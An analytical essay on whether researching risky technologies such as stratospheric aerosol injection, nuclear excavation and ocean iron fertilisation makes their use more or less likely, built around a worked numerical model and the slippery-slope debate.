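# Whether Studying a Risky Technology Deters or Enables Its Use

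## The question and its terms

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes study a technology they hope never to use. People in science policy have long disagreed about whether such research makes use more or less likely. Some think it deters use by exposing flaws. Others think it brings use closer by leaving behind skills, equipment and organisations, whatever the researchers find. A third group thinks research has no fixed effect, and that the outcome depends on who can stop the work and who has to listen to bad news.

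The technologies in dispute have little in common except that they are dangerous. Solar radiation modification (SRM), or solar geoengineering, means reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. The most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, this would mask warming without removing its causes. Erbach (2026) writes in *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that no country currently promotes large-scale use.

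Nuclear excavation means using nuclear explosions to dig canals, harbours or road cuttings. According to Physics Today, the Suez crisis of 1956 prompted Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, to consider digging canals this way. The US Atomic Energy Commission set up its Plowshare Program in 1957, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* records. A fact sheet from the old nuclear test site in Nevada (NNSS, 2023) describes Plowshare as research into whether industrial uses of nuclear explosives were technically and economically feasible.

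Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them, but it allows protective and other peaceful work. A vaccine maker and a weapon maker may need much the same knowledge of a pathogen.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines evaluations in general as "structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain". Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to check whether a model is nearing a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards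 or hold the model back. Twelve companies had published policies on such risks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Four stages

A technology that is eventually used passes through four stages. Paper study covers theory, calculation and computer modelling. Laboratory work adds physical experiments indoors. A field test tries the technology at reduced scale in the setting it is meant for. Use, or deployment, means operating it at full scale for its intended purpose.

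Most research on SRM uses climate models, Erbach reports, with some laboratory work (in cloud chambers at the University of Manchester, for example) and very few outdoor experiments. Research on nuclear excavation went further. In 1968 Livermore set off a row of five nuclear explosives in a test named Buggy, which cut a ditch 903 feet long, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Dugout (Project Plowshare)*. The United States never used nuclear explosives to dig a canal.

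The line between a field test and use is hard to draw. Small outdoor SRM experiments release between a kilogram and a ton of material, and intermediate ones could release up to 1,000 tonnes, according to the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*. Reflective, a non-profit research organisation, has outlined a much larger experiment that would release 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in one hemisphere over one season, at about 250 tonnes a day. Reflective expects satellites to detect the particles for many months but expects no effect on the climate. The amount is less than a five-hundredth of the 17 million tonnes that Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. The experiment's purpose makes it a test, but anyone able to fly 250 tonnes a day into the stratosphere for a season has acquired a good deal of capacity, meaning the knowledge,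 trained people, equipment and materials that would let them use the technology soon after deciding to.

Most proposals are far smaller than that. Nemet (2026), in *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, compiled a dataset of proposed SAI activities and found that plans for early deployment are about ten million times larger than the largest proposed experiments. Researchers could learn a great deal about the atmosphere from tests between those sizes, but Nemet warns that such tests might also make deployment more likely, regardless of the results.

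AI evaluation fits the four stages loosely, because the system being tested is often a finished product. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, covers language models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025. Companies build these models for ordinary use, and the worry is that someone will use them for an attack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* therefore recommends that evaluators ask how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm, as well as which tasks it can complete.

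### A dispute about cause

The dispute is over whether a laboratory programme changes the chance of a field test, and whether a field test changes the chance of use, compared with what would have happened without the research. Every technology now in use went through some kind of study first, but this doesn't show that the study led to the use, since the technology might have been used anyway. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, in which the research was never done, and the cases that historians can study may also be an unrepresentative sample.

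Critics of SRM research often make a slippery-slope argument that research sets off a process likely to end in objectionable use, so governments should restrict it. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, distinguishes logical slopes, in which accepting one practice leaves no principled ground for rejecting the next, from causal slopes, in which one event leads to another. The SRM argument is causal, so it needs evidence about how laboratories, funders and ministries behave. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* points out that some opponents skip the causal step and apply their objections to deployment unchanged to research.

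In Andow's more defensible version of the argument, the process leading from research to a decision may be insensitive, or not sensitive enough, to serious moral reasons against deployment. A few writers have gone further and called deployment the inexorable result of research, which is hard to believe if they mean it literally. On Andow's version, a programme may continue even after researchers find and report a flaw. Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum, the growing resistance of a technical system to changes of course, offers one account of why.

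### Use and harmful use

People debating this question often confuse the chance that anyone uses the technology with the chance that someone uses it and it does serious harm. Research can raise one while lowering the other.

In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, Callies (2019) separates the slippery-slope argument against SAI research into an empirical claim that research will lead to deployment and a moral claim that we have decisive reasons not to deploy. He doubts both. On the moral claim, he argues that serious reasons against an action may not be decisive. A government might have serious reasons against SAI but, in a hot enough future, weightier reasons for it. In that case, it would not necessarily be wrong for research to lead to deployment.

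Much of the public argument looks less like a direct disagreement once any use is distinguished from harmful use. Erbach summarises the two sides. Those who fear a slippery slope say that outdoor experiments require developing aircraft and particles, which states or companies would then probably deploy on a larger scale. Supporters of research reply that dangerous emergency deployment becomes more likely without a solid knowledge base. The first claim is about any use and the second is about harmful use, so both could be true of the same programme.

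### A worked example

An invented example makes this exact. None of the figures describes a real technology, and readers who dislike them can put in their own.

Suppose a government faces 1,000 risky options, 400 of which would turn out harmful. Without research, the government cannot tell the harmful options from the others and uses 20% of each kind. It uses 200 options in all, and 80 of those do harm. So the chance of use is 20% and the chance of harmful use is 8%.

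Now suppose researchers examine every option first. They detect harm 80% of the time and never condemn a harmless option, so they condemn 320 of the 400 harmful options and pass the other 80 along with all 600 harmless ones. A pass is encouraging, so the government uses half of the 680 options that pass, or 340, of which 40 are harmful. It usually respects a bad verdict but still uses 2% of the 320 condemned options, which adds 6.4 harmful ones. In total, the government uses 346.4 of the 1,000 options (about 35%), including 46.4 harmful ones (about 4.6% of the 1,000).

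Research has raised use by nearly three-quarters and cut harmful use by more than two-fifths. Whether it counts as an enabler or a deterrent depends on whether we measure all use or only harmful use.

If everything else stays the same but the government uses condemned options 20% of the time, exactly as often as it would have without the research, harmful use becomes 40 plus 64, or 104 in 1,000 (10.4%). This is worse than no research. The condemned options do no more damage than they would have done anyway, but the government now uses half of the 80 harmful options that were wrongly judged safe, when it would otherwise have used a fifth of them.

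The break-even point lies between these two cases. Research leaves harmful use at 8% when misses and ignored warnings total 80 in 1,000. Misses account for 40, so ignored warnings must account for the other 40, which is 12.5% of 320.

| Case | Chance of any use | Chance of harmful use | Share of uses that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Research, 2% of condemned options used | 34.6% | 4.6% | 13% |
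| Research, 12.5% of condemned options used (break-even) | 38% | 8% | 21% |
| Research, 20% of condemned options used | 40.4% | 10.4% | 26% |

The last column can mislead. Even in the bottom row, where research has made harmful use more common, a smaller share of the options in use do harm than if there had been no research. An observer who looked only at deployed technologies would find them safer than before and might credit the research, even though total harm had increased.

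In general terms, write *u* for the chance of use without research, *d* for the share of harmful options that researchers detect, *p* for the chance of use after a pass and *c* for the chance of use after a condemnation. Research lowers harmful use when

(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × *c* < *u*

and the break-even value of *c* is (*u* − (1 − *d*) × *p*) / *d*, here (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.125. The 40% has dropped out. How likely the option is to be harmful affects how much is at stake, but it has no bearing on whether research helps or hurts on this measure. That matters for the opponents, described by Legal Planet, who regard SRM research as superfluous because they are already certain that deployment could never be warranted. Suppose they are right and every option is harmful. On the first set of figures research still cuts use from 20% to 11.6%, because the people who decide did not share the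 certainty and the findings persuaded some of them.

### Where the views part

The camps can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree, because they would fill in different values.

Much depends on *c*, how often decision-makers ignore bad findings. This is Andow's insensitivity expressed as a number, and nobody has a good estimate of it for SRM. In 2022 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, recorded "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow replies that the panel assessed the wrong thing, since under the precautionary principle a credible threat of a slope is enough to justify safeguards. But Erbach notes that supporters of SRM research invoke the same principle, arguing that stopping the research would give up a possible defence against dangerous warming.

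Supporters of research are in effect worried that *u* is high. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, argue that panicked states might deploy an untested technology in a climate emergency. If that is likely, even mediocre research is worth having, but the case for research weakens fast as the likelihood falls. If *u* is halved to 10% in the example, the chance of harmful use without research is only 4%. The chance with well-heeded research is 4.6%, so the research now makes matters slightly worse, and it would break even only if no warnings were ignored.

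A third disagreement is about how much a good finding promotes use. If the government uses 80% of the options that pass, rather than 50%, the break-even drops from 12.5% to 5%. Some of that promotion is an intended result of research, and whether making a technology safer leads people to use more of it is a separate question. But tests can miss harmful options. With the other figures unchanged, researchers in the example must catch at least 62.5% of harmful options before their work reduces harmful use at all. That could be hard to achieve for SRM. Erbach reports that it may not be possible to fully assess the effects of large-scale deployment beforehand.

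The example so far has only one government, but others can use published research too. Suppose a second government could not have used the technology without that research, and now uses 10% of all options regardless of the verdict or what the first government does. The first government still makes harmful use of 46.4 options in 1,000. The second uses a tenth of the other 353.6 harmful ones, which raises the chance of harmful use by at least one of them to 8.2% and wipes out the whole benefit. Publication can also deter a government that would otherwise have gone ahead without knowing the risks. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the second party needs besides knowledge. For SAI, it would need special high-altitude aircraft, which Erbach says would take around a decade to develop. Someone using a published method to make a pathogen more dangerous needs much less.

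## The case that research deters use

People who hold this view expect honest testing to rule out more bad ideas than it promotes. Backers of an untested idea can assume that it will be cheap, effective and safe, because it has not yet had a chance to fail. Field tests expose flaws that theory did not predict, and in some fields most candidates fail. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. A government that refuses to test an option is left with the backers' optimistic assumptions, and may act on them in an emergency.

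Bodansky and Parker apply this reasoning to SRM. If researchers find that SAI is infeasible or too dangerous, governments will lose interest. If they find that it works, it stays available as a way to limit climate damage. If they find more complications and settle nothing, Bodansky and Parker still see a benefit, because politicians who know how much is uncertain are less likely to trust in an easy fix. This argument deserves some suspicion because any finding would count in favor of research. Opponents fear the case in which SAI looks workable, and in that case research probably would make SAI more likely to be used, though perhaps not in harmful ways.

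The same essay addresses moral hazard, the worry that people who expect a technical fix will put less effort into cutting emissions. Its main evidence is an experiment in which a team at Yale gave British and American participants information about either climate intervention or regulating pollution. Those who read about climate intervention were slightly more concerned about climate change. Bodansky and Parker concede that experts and policymakers may react differently from the public. The experiment also measured attitudes, which have little bearing on whether a research programme ends in deployment.

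### Ignorance in a crisis

In a 2019 article for Project Syndicate, David Keith says it is plausible that a climate catastrophe before the middle of the century will push some governments to consider SRM. Leaders who refuse to debate SRM or fund research on it now may hope to prevent misuse, but he thinks they could be making it more likely. The economics blog Conversable Economist argues that an idea nobody has researched always keeps a certain attraction, especially in an emergency.

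Ignorance does seem likely to tempt a desperate government to use an untested technology, but neither Keith nor Bodansky and Parker give an example of a government that panicked and did so on a large scale. SAI would probably require a decade of work on aircraft, and a government that hadn't done that work could not deploy it at scale in the middle of a crisis. A lack of research can therefore prevent use as well as make it more tempting. The crisis argument is stronger for technologies that need only ordinary equipment.

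In *Toward a Responsible Solar Geoengineering Research Program* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), Keith calls overconfidence the biggest risk of studying SRM. Programmes with strong central management tend to settle on one answer and play down awkward facts, and he doubts that anyone can develop a technology creatively while thinking critically about all the ways it could fail. He would therefore split the research between "blue" teams, which would design the best deployment system they could, and independent "red" teams, which would get most of the effort and look for risks and failures. He also wants everything published openly and a more varied group of researchers, because the existing community, he admits, is small and prone to groupthink.

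Keith says that the blue teams should specify the material, the means of delivery, the monitoring and how operators would adjust the dose, because otherwise the red teams will waste their time criticizing schemes that nobody would use. This is sensible, but a detailed design for a deployment system is also a large part of the capacity to deploy. A better design makes the red teams' criticism more useful, but it also leaves less work for a government that decides to ignore that criticism and deploy.

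Keith replies that SRM is unlikely to produce strong lock-in, where a technology becomes too costly or too politically entrenched to abandon. Estimates put the direct cost of large-scale deployment at a few billion dollars a year, nobody could charge individuals for the cooling, and governments could hire many competing suppliers, so there would be little concentrated profit to defend. This is a reasonable answer about companies, but it leaves out laboratories and agencies that depend on research budgets. Keith also wrote in 2017 that if the Trump administration gutted climate policy and funded SRM as a substitute for cutting emissions, researchers' best option might be to refuse the money.

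### An expert workshop

If research tended to slide into deployment, experts imagining the next twenty years might be expected to foresee it. Rob Bellamy and Peter Healey, in *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (2018), describe a one-day workshop in London where 16 people tried to imagine those years. The participants came from government, industry, universities, research funders and campaigning organisations, and most worked in Britain. They split into four groups of four, and each group took two ideas from a list of four: SAI, brightening clouds over the sea with salt spray, capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and burning plants for energy while burying the carbon dioxide. Two groups considered each idea separately. The groups drew timelines of research and regulation, marking points where events might change course, and all four chose to work forwards from the present instead of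 backwards from an imagined outcome.

The timelines included many obstacles, such as limited funding, the lack of a global carbon price and disputes over who would compensate the losers. One of the groups that discussed SAI doubted that anyone would ever use it but expected research to continue. Bellamy and Healey concluded that these technologies faced an "uphill struggle" more than a slippery slope, and that governments should encourage research responsibly instead of mainly constraining it.

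This is thin evidence for deterrence, because it records what 16 people expected, and they may have been wrong. Bellamy and Healey say that later exercises should involve more developing countries and the general public, and they don't dismiss concern about slippery slopes. The inference is also a problem, because a field with little money and few staff will have little momentum, and people who fear a slippery slope expect momentum to build once the field has more of both.

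The participants' reasons also supported both sides. The group that doubted SAI's prospects also thought that a small island state might deploy it as an act of civil disobedience, and that China could deploy it at short notice. Both SAI groups thought that research could speed up as climate damage mounted. One group imagined that technical doubts might end research on cloud brightening and that promising results might drive it forward, as the deterrence view requires. But the same group thought that research on burning plants and burying the carbon was unlikely to reveal any problem that would lead people to abandon the idea.

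### Adding iron to the ocean

Ocean iron fertilisation, which the workshop did not cover, is the best historical example for the view that research deters use. Phytoplankton, the microscopic plant-like organisms that drift near the sea surface, take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Across large areas of ocean they have plenty of other nutrients but too little iron. Bodansky and Parker trace the proposal to 1988, when the oceanographer John Martin and the science writer John Gribbin suggested adding iron to slow global warming. Martin reportedly joked that half a tanker of iron would bring on another ice age.

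For this to work, the iron has to cause a bloom, and the bloom has to draw carbon dioxide out of the surface water. That water must then absorb more carbon dioxide from the air before it sinks. Enough of the dead material must also fall below the depth that winter storms stir up, or the carbon returns to the atmosphere.

Scientists tested ocean iron fertilization at sea thirteen times between 1993 and 2009. *Next steps for assessing ocean iron fertilization for marine carbon dioxide removal* (Ken Buesseler and colleagues, 2024) describes how ships released iron sulphate into patches of 25 to 300 square kilometres, along with an inert tracer so that crews could follow the treated water. Scientists then watched the patches for two to six weeks. The experiments confirmed that iron makes phytoplankton grow in some parts of the ocean.

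The experiments showed much less clearly how much carbon reached the deep ocean. The best result came from a German-led expedition to the Southern Ocean in 2004. In 2012, Victor Smetacek and colleagues reported that at least half of the bloom had sunk below 1,000 metres. In most of the other experiments, scientists either found little extra carbon sinking to great depths or had to leave before they could find out. During an Indian and German experiment in 2009, small animals ate much of the bloom and little of it sank.

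The experiments may also have been too small to test iron fairly. Buesseler and colleagues explain that untreated water mixes in from the edges of a small patch and thins the bloom, so fewer particles clump together and sink. Instruments hanging below a small patch can easily miss the particles that do sink. Measuring how long the carbon would stay down was also not the main purpose of these studies.

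Bodansky and Parker say that the experiments cast doubt on iron fertilisation as a way to store carbon and raised concerns about side effects. The first point is fair if "doubt" isn't taken to mean that the method failed. The side effects are harder to judge. A large programme could use up nutrients that fisheries downstream depend on. As sinking material decays, it could also remove oxygen from deeper water, make that water more acidic and release nitrous oxide and methane, which are greenhouse gases. Buesseler and colleagues report that scientists checked for such effects in several trials and found none that would cancel the climate benefit or permanently change local ecosystems. Buesseler and colleagues want to run new trials, so they have an interest in saying this, and tracking a patch for a few weeks cannot show what decades of fertilisation would do.

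### Why interest fell

Interest in iron fertilisation clearly fell. Major policy reports became less favourable to it, as Bodansky and Parker recount, and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon dioxide. Bodansky and Parker cite a study of experts who favoured a mixture of carbon removal methods. Fewer than one in ten wanted to include iron fertilisation, and the experts' main reasons were its effectiveness and side effects. Keith also wrote in 2017 that hopes for the method had faded.

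Bodansky and Parker attribute this to the results, but campaigners and regulators were pressing for the same outcome. In 2007 an American company called Planktos was planning to release iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. It gave up early the next year, short of money and blaming its opponents. Later in 2008, the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties that restrict dumping at sea, agreed that countries should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. After protests, Germany's research ministry suspended even the Indian and German research experiment for an environmental review before letting it go ahead. In 2010 the treaty parties adopted a framework for deciding which proposals counted as research.

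The 2008 resolution was not binding, and in July 2012 a company backed by an Indigenous village in British Columbia hired a fishing boat and dumped about 100 tonnes of iron-rich material in the Pacific, west of Haida Gwaii. The company hoped to feed salmon and sell carbon credits. Russ George, who had previously run Planktos, helped lead the project. No regulator had given permission, and the Canadian government opened an investigation. The following year the parties to the London Protocol adopted a binding amendment on marine geoengineering, but a decade later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

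The release off Canada is awkward for both sides. Nearly twenty years of public experiments had not deterred George, who needed only a fishing boat and a cheap chemical. But the experiments had led few others to do the same. The episode also suggests that the crisis argument is stronger for iron than for SAI, since a desperate government could start fertilising the sea within months.

The timing suggests that the science was only partly responsible for the decline. Planktos collapsed before the last experiment, so campaigners and nervous investors deserve much of the credit for stopping early commercial use. Smetacek's team published the most encouraging evidence so far in 2012, but no new series of experiments followed. That evidence should have revived some interest if funders had been responding only to results. I think poor results mostly explain the cooler policy reports, and opposition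 and law mostly explain the lack of commercial projects, but nobody has properly separated these causes.

### The return of iron research

Researchers have since returned to iron fertilisation. The consortium Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions started in 2022 and had more than 60 members at 37 institutions in nine countries, according to slides on the National Academies website. When Buesseler and his colleagues published their plan in September 2024, Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Newly Published Article Outlines Case for Considering Adding Iron to the Ocean* quoted him as saying that marine scientists had not come together behind a specific iron research plan for more than a decade.

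The planned trials in the north-east Pacific would last about a year and cover 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. Computer modelling suggests that 100 tonnes of iron spread over the largest patch would carry the equivalent of 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide down to 200 metres within 90 days. But carbon there has to sink to about 500 metres to stay out of the atmosphere for a century, so less would be stored long term. Even at the modelled rate, removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would take 5,000 to 10,000 such releases and 500,000 to a million tonnes of iron.

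By February 2026 the researchers were proposing something more modest, a trial of about 1,000 square kilometres lasting more than three to six months, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Scientists outline case for next-generation ocean iron fertilization field trials* (2026). They would set "off-ramps" in advance, stopping the iron releases or the experiments altogether if oxygen levels, other greenhouse gases or harmful algae approached agreed limits. They would also have to show that the water returned to its natural state. These conditions guard against environmental damage, but they would not necessarily end the programme if too little carbon sank.

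Ocean Visions, a non-profit group, reported in February 2026 that methods based on phytoplankton could contribute meaningfully to carbon removal, but that major uncertainties remained about how well they worked and what harm they might do. In July the writer Quico Toro went much further, arguing in *Natural experiments prove phytoplankton carbon removal works* (2026) that dust storms, volcanoes and other natural sources of minerals had already settled the question. Natural blooms can show that added nutrients feed phytoplankton, but this was never the main doubt. A September update to the National Academies' *A Research Strategy for Ocean-based Carbon Dioxide Removal and Sequestration* judged that ocean-based removal was advancing but that its viability was still in question. The same month, Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles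 for responsible research* (2026) announced a coalition to coordinate iron research and set common standards.

Regulators have allowed for this research without approving deployment. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* reports that in October 2026 the parties to the London treaties adopted new frameworks for assessing research on ocean fertilisation and two other methods. Researchers must show a legitimate scientific purpose, assess the risks, consult the people affected and publish their monitoring. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* stresses that the frameworks do not generally permit commercial projects. The parties want more research before they consider anything beyond the research stage.

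Experience with another ocean method suggests that a careful team can get a permit. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent a year reviewing a plan to make seawater less acidic with lye and approved it in April 2025. That August, researchers released 16,500 gallons of lye in the Gulf of Maine, according to Hindustan Times' *In 2025, scientists poured 16,500 gallons of pink lye into the ocean*.

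### Deterred or delayed

The revival of iron fertilisation weakens Bodansky and Parker's example, though they did say in 2021 that some scientific interest remained and was reasonable. If the early trials never properly measured long-term storage, they cannot have shown that the technique doesn't store carbon. Governments and funders may have dropped it because of a conclusion the science did not support, in which case the apparent deterrence was partly a mistake that the revival corrects.

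If the doubts were instead justified, an unfavorable finding has to keep deterring use for a long time. In the example of the 1,000 risky options, research broke even when the government used 12.5% of the options with unfavorable findings. If the example covers fifty years, each of those options can have only about a 2.6% chance of being used per decade, so warnings that people forget after ten years would not be enough.

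Renewed research is still a long way from renewed use, and the delay has been useful. In 2007 a company was preparing to sell carbon credits for a process whose long-term effect nobody had measured. The researchers now proposing trials say they will measure it, and their consortium does not sell credits. But Buesseler and colleagues also want to produce open protocols for fertilising the ocean at full scale. They acknowledge that, if the results are good and people judge the method responsible and ethical, these protocols may speed up its use by companies and governments.

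## The case that research makes use likelier

Buesseler and his colleagues accept that their protocols for fertilising the ocean may help companies do it. People who think research enables use see a similar risk in most research programmes. Besides findings, a programme produces methods, equipment, trained staff and organisations that need the next grant, and these remain even when the findings are discouraging.

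### Technological momentum

Historians used to argue about whether technology shapes society or the reverse. The historian Thomas Hughes replied in *Technological Momentum* (1994) that the answer depends on the age of the technological system, which includes the hardware and the firms and people that run it. People outside a young system can shape it fairly easily. As the system grows, it becomes harder for them to change and influences them more.

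Hughes's main example is the Electric Bond and Share Company, which General Electric set up in 1905 and which controlled American electricity utilities. By the 1920s it rivalled a large railway in capital, customers and influence on governments. Electrical engineers and the schools that trained them had a stake in its growth. Hughes is inclined to count some state regulators as part of the system too, if the company had enough influence over them. He thinks only a very large event could have changed such a company's course. The Great Depression did, by turning the public against holding companies and making it easy for Congress to restrict them in 1935.

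Momentum can also lead to uses nobody intended, because organisations look for new work for the plants and staff they already have. During the First World War, the German chemical firm BASF built costly high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives and fertiliser. After the war, the plants and their engineers had too little to do, so managers looked for other uses. They started with methanol and then tried to make petrol from coal, which became the firm's largest research investment of the Weimar years. The Nazi government later bought large amounts of the petrol.

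Both companies are imperfect evidence about research, because their technologies were already in use. One sold electricity to customers and the other had supplied an army. A few laboratories running climate models have very little of this momentum, so on Hughes's account they should be easy to redirect. That gives opponents of SRM research a reason to act early, but it also suggests that a small programme poses little threat yet.

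Hughes never thought that technology was unstoppable. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* recounts his story of small-town councils that held up British electrification for years. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) blames laws that protected local government for leaving London with 65 separate electricity utilities early in the twentieth century. The field may also have a selection effect. In *Transformations of large technical systems*, Geels points out that most research on large technical systems stops once they gain momentum, and that few scholars have asked how anyone overcomes it.

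### Researchers as a lobby

The philosopher Dale Jamieson raised a similar worry about geoengineering in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996). He argued that research often leads to development without anyone properly deciding that it should. One reason is a cultural habit of thinking that if something can be done, it should be. The other is that a research programme creates what this report calls a research constituency, the people and organisations whose jobs, budgets or standing depend on the work continuing. Jamieson says this is well documented in medicine. Officials rely on the researchers for expert advice, and the researchers tend to promise a great deal, so officials find it hard to turn them down. The government may commit itself before anyone examines the ethics.

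Jamieson still reluctantly supported research, because geoengineering might one day be the lesser of two evils, but only with ethical review at every stage. He saw the Human Genome Project, which was spending four to six per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social studies, as an imperfect but useful precedent.

*Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (Gardiner, 2010) responds to a proposal by Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, that scientists research geoengineering and publish the results while agreeing not to test or deploy it. Gardiner doubts that the work could be stopped at research and publication. Big projects tend to get finished once started, partly because people want to justify the money already spent and partly because a project usually creates institutions whose mission is to promote it. The best time to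 stop one may therefore be before those institutions exist. He adds that a rogue government or engineer could read the published papers and ignore the scientists' agreement.

The legal scholar Albert Lin goes further, saying in a passage that Andow quotes that even very basic and safe research creates a scientific lobby for development and eventual deployment. In 2019, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon was more concerned with lock-in and the wrong it might do to future people. SAI has an unusual form of lock-in, because it hides warming without removing the greenhouse gases. Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, explains that if operators stopped a large programme while those gases remained, temperatures would rise too fast for people to adapt. Later generations might therefore have to continue a programme they had not chosen.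 This lock-in begins only with deployment, but the pressures Jamieson and Gardiner describe could begin earlier, in a laboratory.

These arguments establish that researchers have an interest in more research, but not that they have an interest in use. A scientist funded by grants to study the stratosphere may benefit more from another decade of uncertainty than from a deployment run by an air force. The lobby that Lin fears is more likely to come from engineers and companies whose income depends on building the equipment.

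### Five routes from research to use

*The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* (Tang, 2023) sorts the processes that critics have called a "slippery slope" into five types. There are examples of each type in other technologies, some of them less alarming than the theory suggests.

Research can make a technology cheaper and better until people want to use it. Solar panels were once practical mainly for satellites and remote sites, but decades of research and growing production made them one of the cheapest sources of electricity. Tang groups this effect with sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a project because one has already spent so much on it. The British and French governments kept paying for the supersonic airliner Concorde long after its commercial prospects were poor, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service. Sunk costs seem the greater danger with SAI. Several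 governments could already afford the estimated running costs, so a further fall in price would change little, but a government that had spent ten years developing special aircraft might feel obliged to fly them.

Normalisation makes a shocking idea ordinary. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that there was a taboo against publishing papers on geoengineering until 2006, and only one or two appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published an article on it, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing a year. Gardiner notes that Crutzen called cutting emissions "by far the preferred way" to deal with climate change and turned to SAI because he thought governments would not do it. His reputation still made the subject respectable. In the two decades since, SAI has gained a place in journals and research budgets, but no government has deployed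 it.

A programme can also shift power towards people who favour the technology. From 1954 until Congress broke it up twenty years later, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Young expects something similar with SAI among security officials. They find climate change hard to deal with because it has no obvious enemy or quick remedy, but a fleet of aircraft that could cool the planet would turn it into the sort of emergency they know how to handle. She thinks the United States is more likely than India or China to deploy SAI alone, even though it is less exposed to climate damage, because it could resist sanctions and would not want anyone else in control. She argues mostly by analogy with nuclear weapons and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These analogies show how officials might behave if they came to see SAI as a security matter, but they are much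 weaker evidence of how likely officials are to see it that way.

Hype brings in money and supporters before anyone knows whether a technology works. It often doesn't lead to widespread use. Three times since about 1840, engineers and investors have thought fuel cells were about to be widely adopted, but each time technical problems and better rivals prevented it, and fuel cells are still a niche product. Hype is more dangerous when the technology is cheap and quick to use, as iron fertilisation was for the company Planktos.

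The last of Tang's routes is step-by-step development, in which each experiment makes a slightly larger one look reasonable. A test can turn into use without a separate decision, as when a Soviet test explosion in 1965 left a crater that became a reservoir. Nemet found a huge gap between proposed SAI experiments and early deployment, which leaves room for many small steps. Andow, however, thinks the SRM argument depends on what happens to the institutions rather than on a chain of similar steps.

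Tang says that the feedback loops may seem unlikely at present but that the future is too uncertain to dismiss them, especially for a technology as accessible and powerful as SAI. He also distinguishes a slippery slope, which is a process, from lock-in, which is a state that the process may reach. From this he concludes, surprisingly, that creating some short-term lock-in is better than leaving the loops unchecked. This advice is easier to accept if governments entrench rules for SAI than if they entrench SAI itself.

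### The slippery slope as an argument

Callies sets out the argument against SAI research like this:

1. Researching SAI will result in its deployment.
2. The moral reasons against deploying it are decisive.
3. So it is wrong to research SAI.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Callies thinks both are doubtful. He challenges the first by citing the drug industry, where only about one compound in nine gets from research to development. Even a finished technology may go unused. South Africa built nuclear weapons after a couple of decades of research and then dismantled them. He challenges the second premise by saying that nobody can yet compare all the reasons for and against deployment, because they depend on the side effects of SAI and on how bad the climate becomes. More research may be the only way to discover those side effects.

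Neither of Callies's examples closely resembles SAI. Drug companies abandon compounds in a system where regulators can refuse to license them, but Callies himself complained in 2019 that no regulator oversaw geoengineering. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons because of political changes as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, not because of a research finding. A nuclear weapon can also be useful to its owner without being detonated, whereas SAI does nothing until someone uses it. The examples do show that research doesn't always lead to use, but few opponents of research need to claim that it does.

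This is roughly how Andow replies. He accepts that Callies has defeated the argument as Callies states it, and offers a version that does without certainty:

1. There is a credible threat that a serious and unregulated research programme will create momentum, so that the process leading to a decision on deployment is not sensitive enough to serious moral objections, with catastrophic results.
2. The right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, which can include not doing the thing that poses the threat.
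3. Therefore, we should take precautions, which include not starting such a programme unless effective governance can counter the momentum.

The change to the first premise matters because, in the example of the 1,000 risky options, research stopped reducing harm once the government ignored one warning in eight. Momentum could therefore fall a long way short of making deployment inevitable and still cancel the benefit of research. Andow is also right that it is uncertain both what SAI would do to the climate and what a research programme would do to the institutions that have to judge it. Callies's advice to do more research helps with the uncertainty about the climate, but it could make the institutions worse.

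The argument's weak point is the word "credible", for which Andow gives no threshold. He acknowledges that he has neither shown that the threat is credible nor defended the precautionary principle. He thinks the threat's credibility will depend on the kind of research. A computer model probably doesn't pose a credible threat, but a fleet of test aircraft might.

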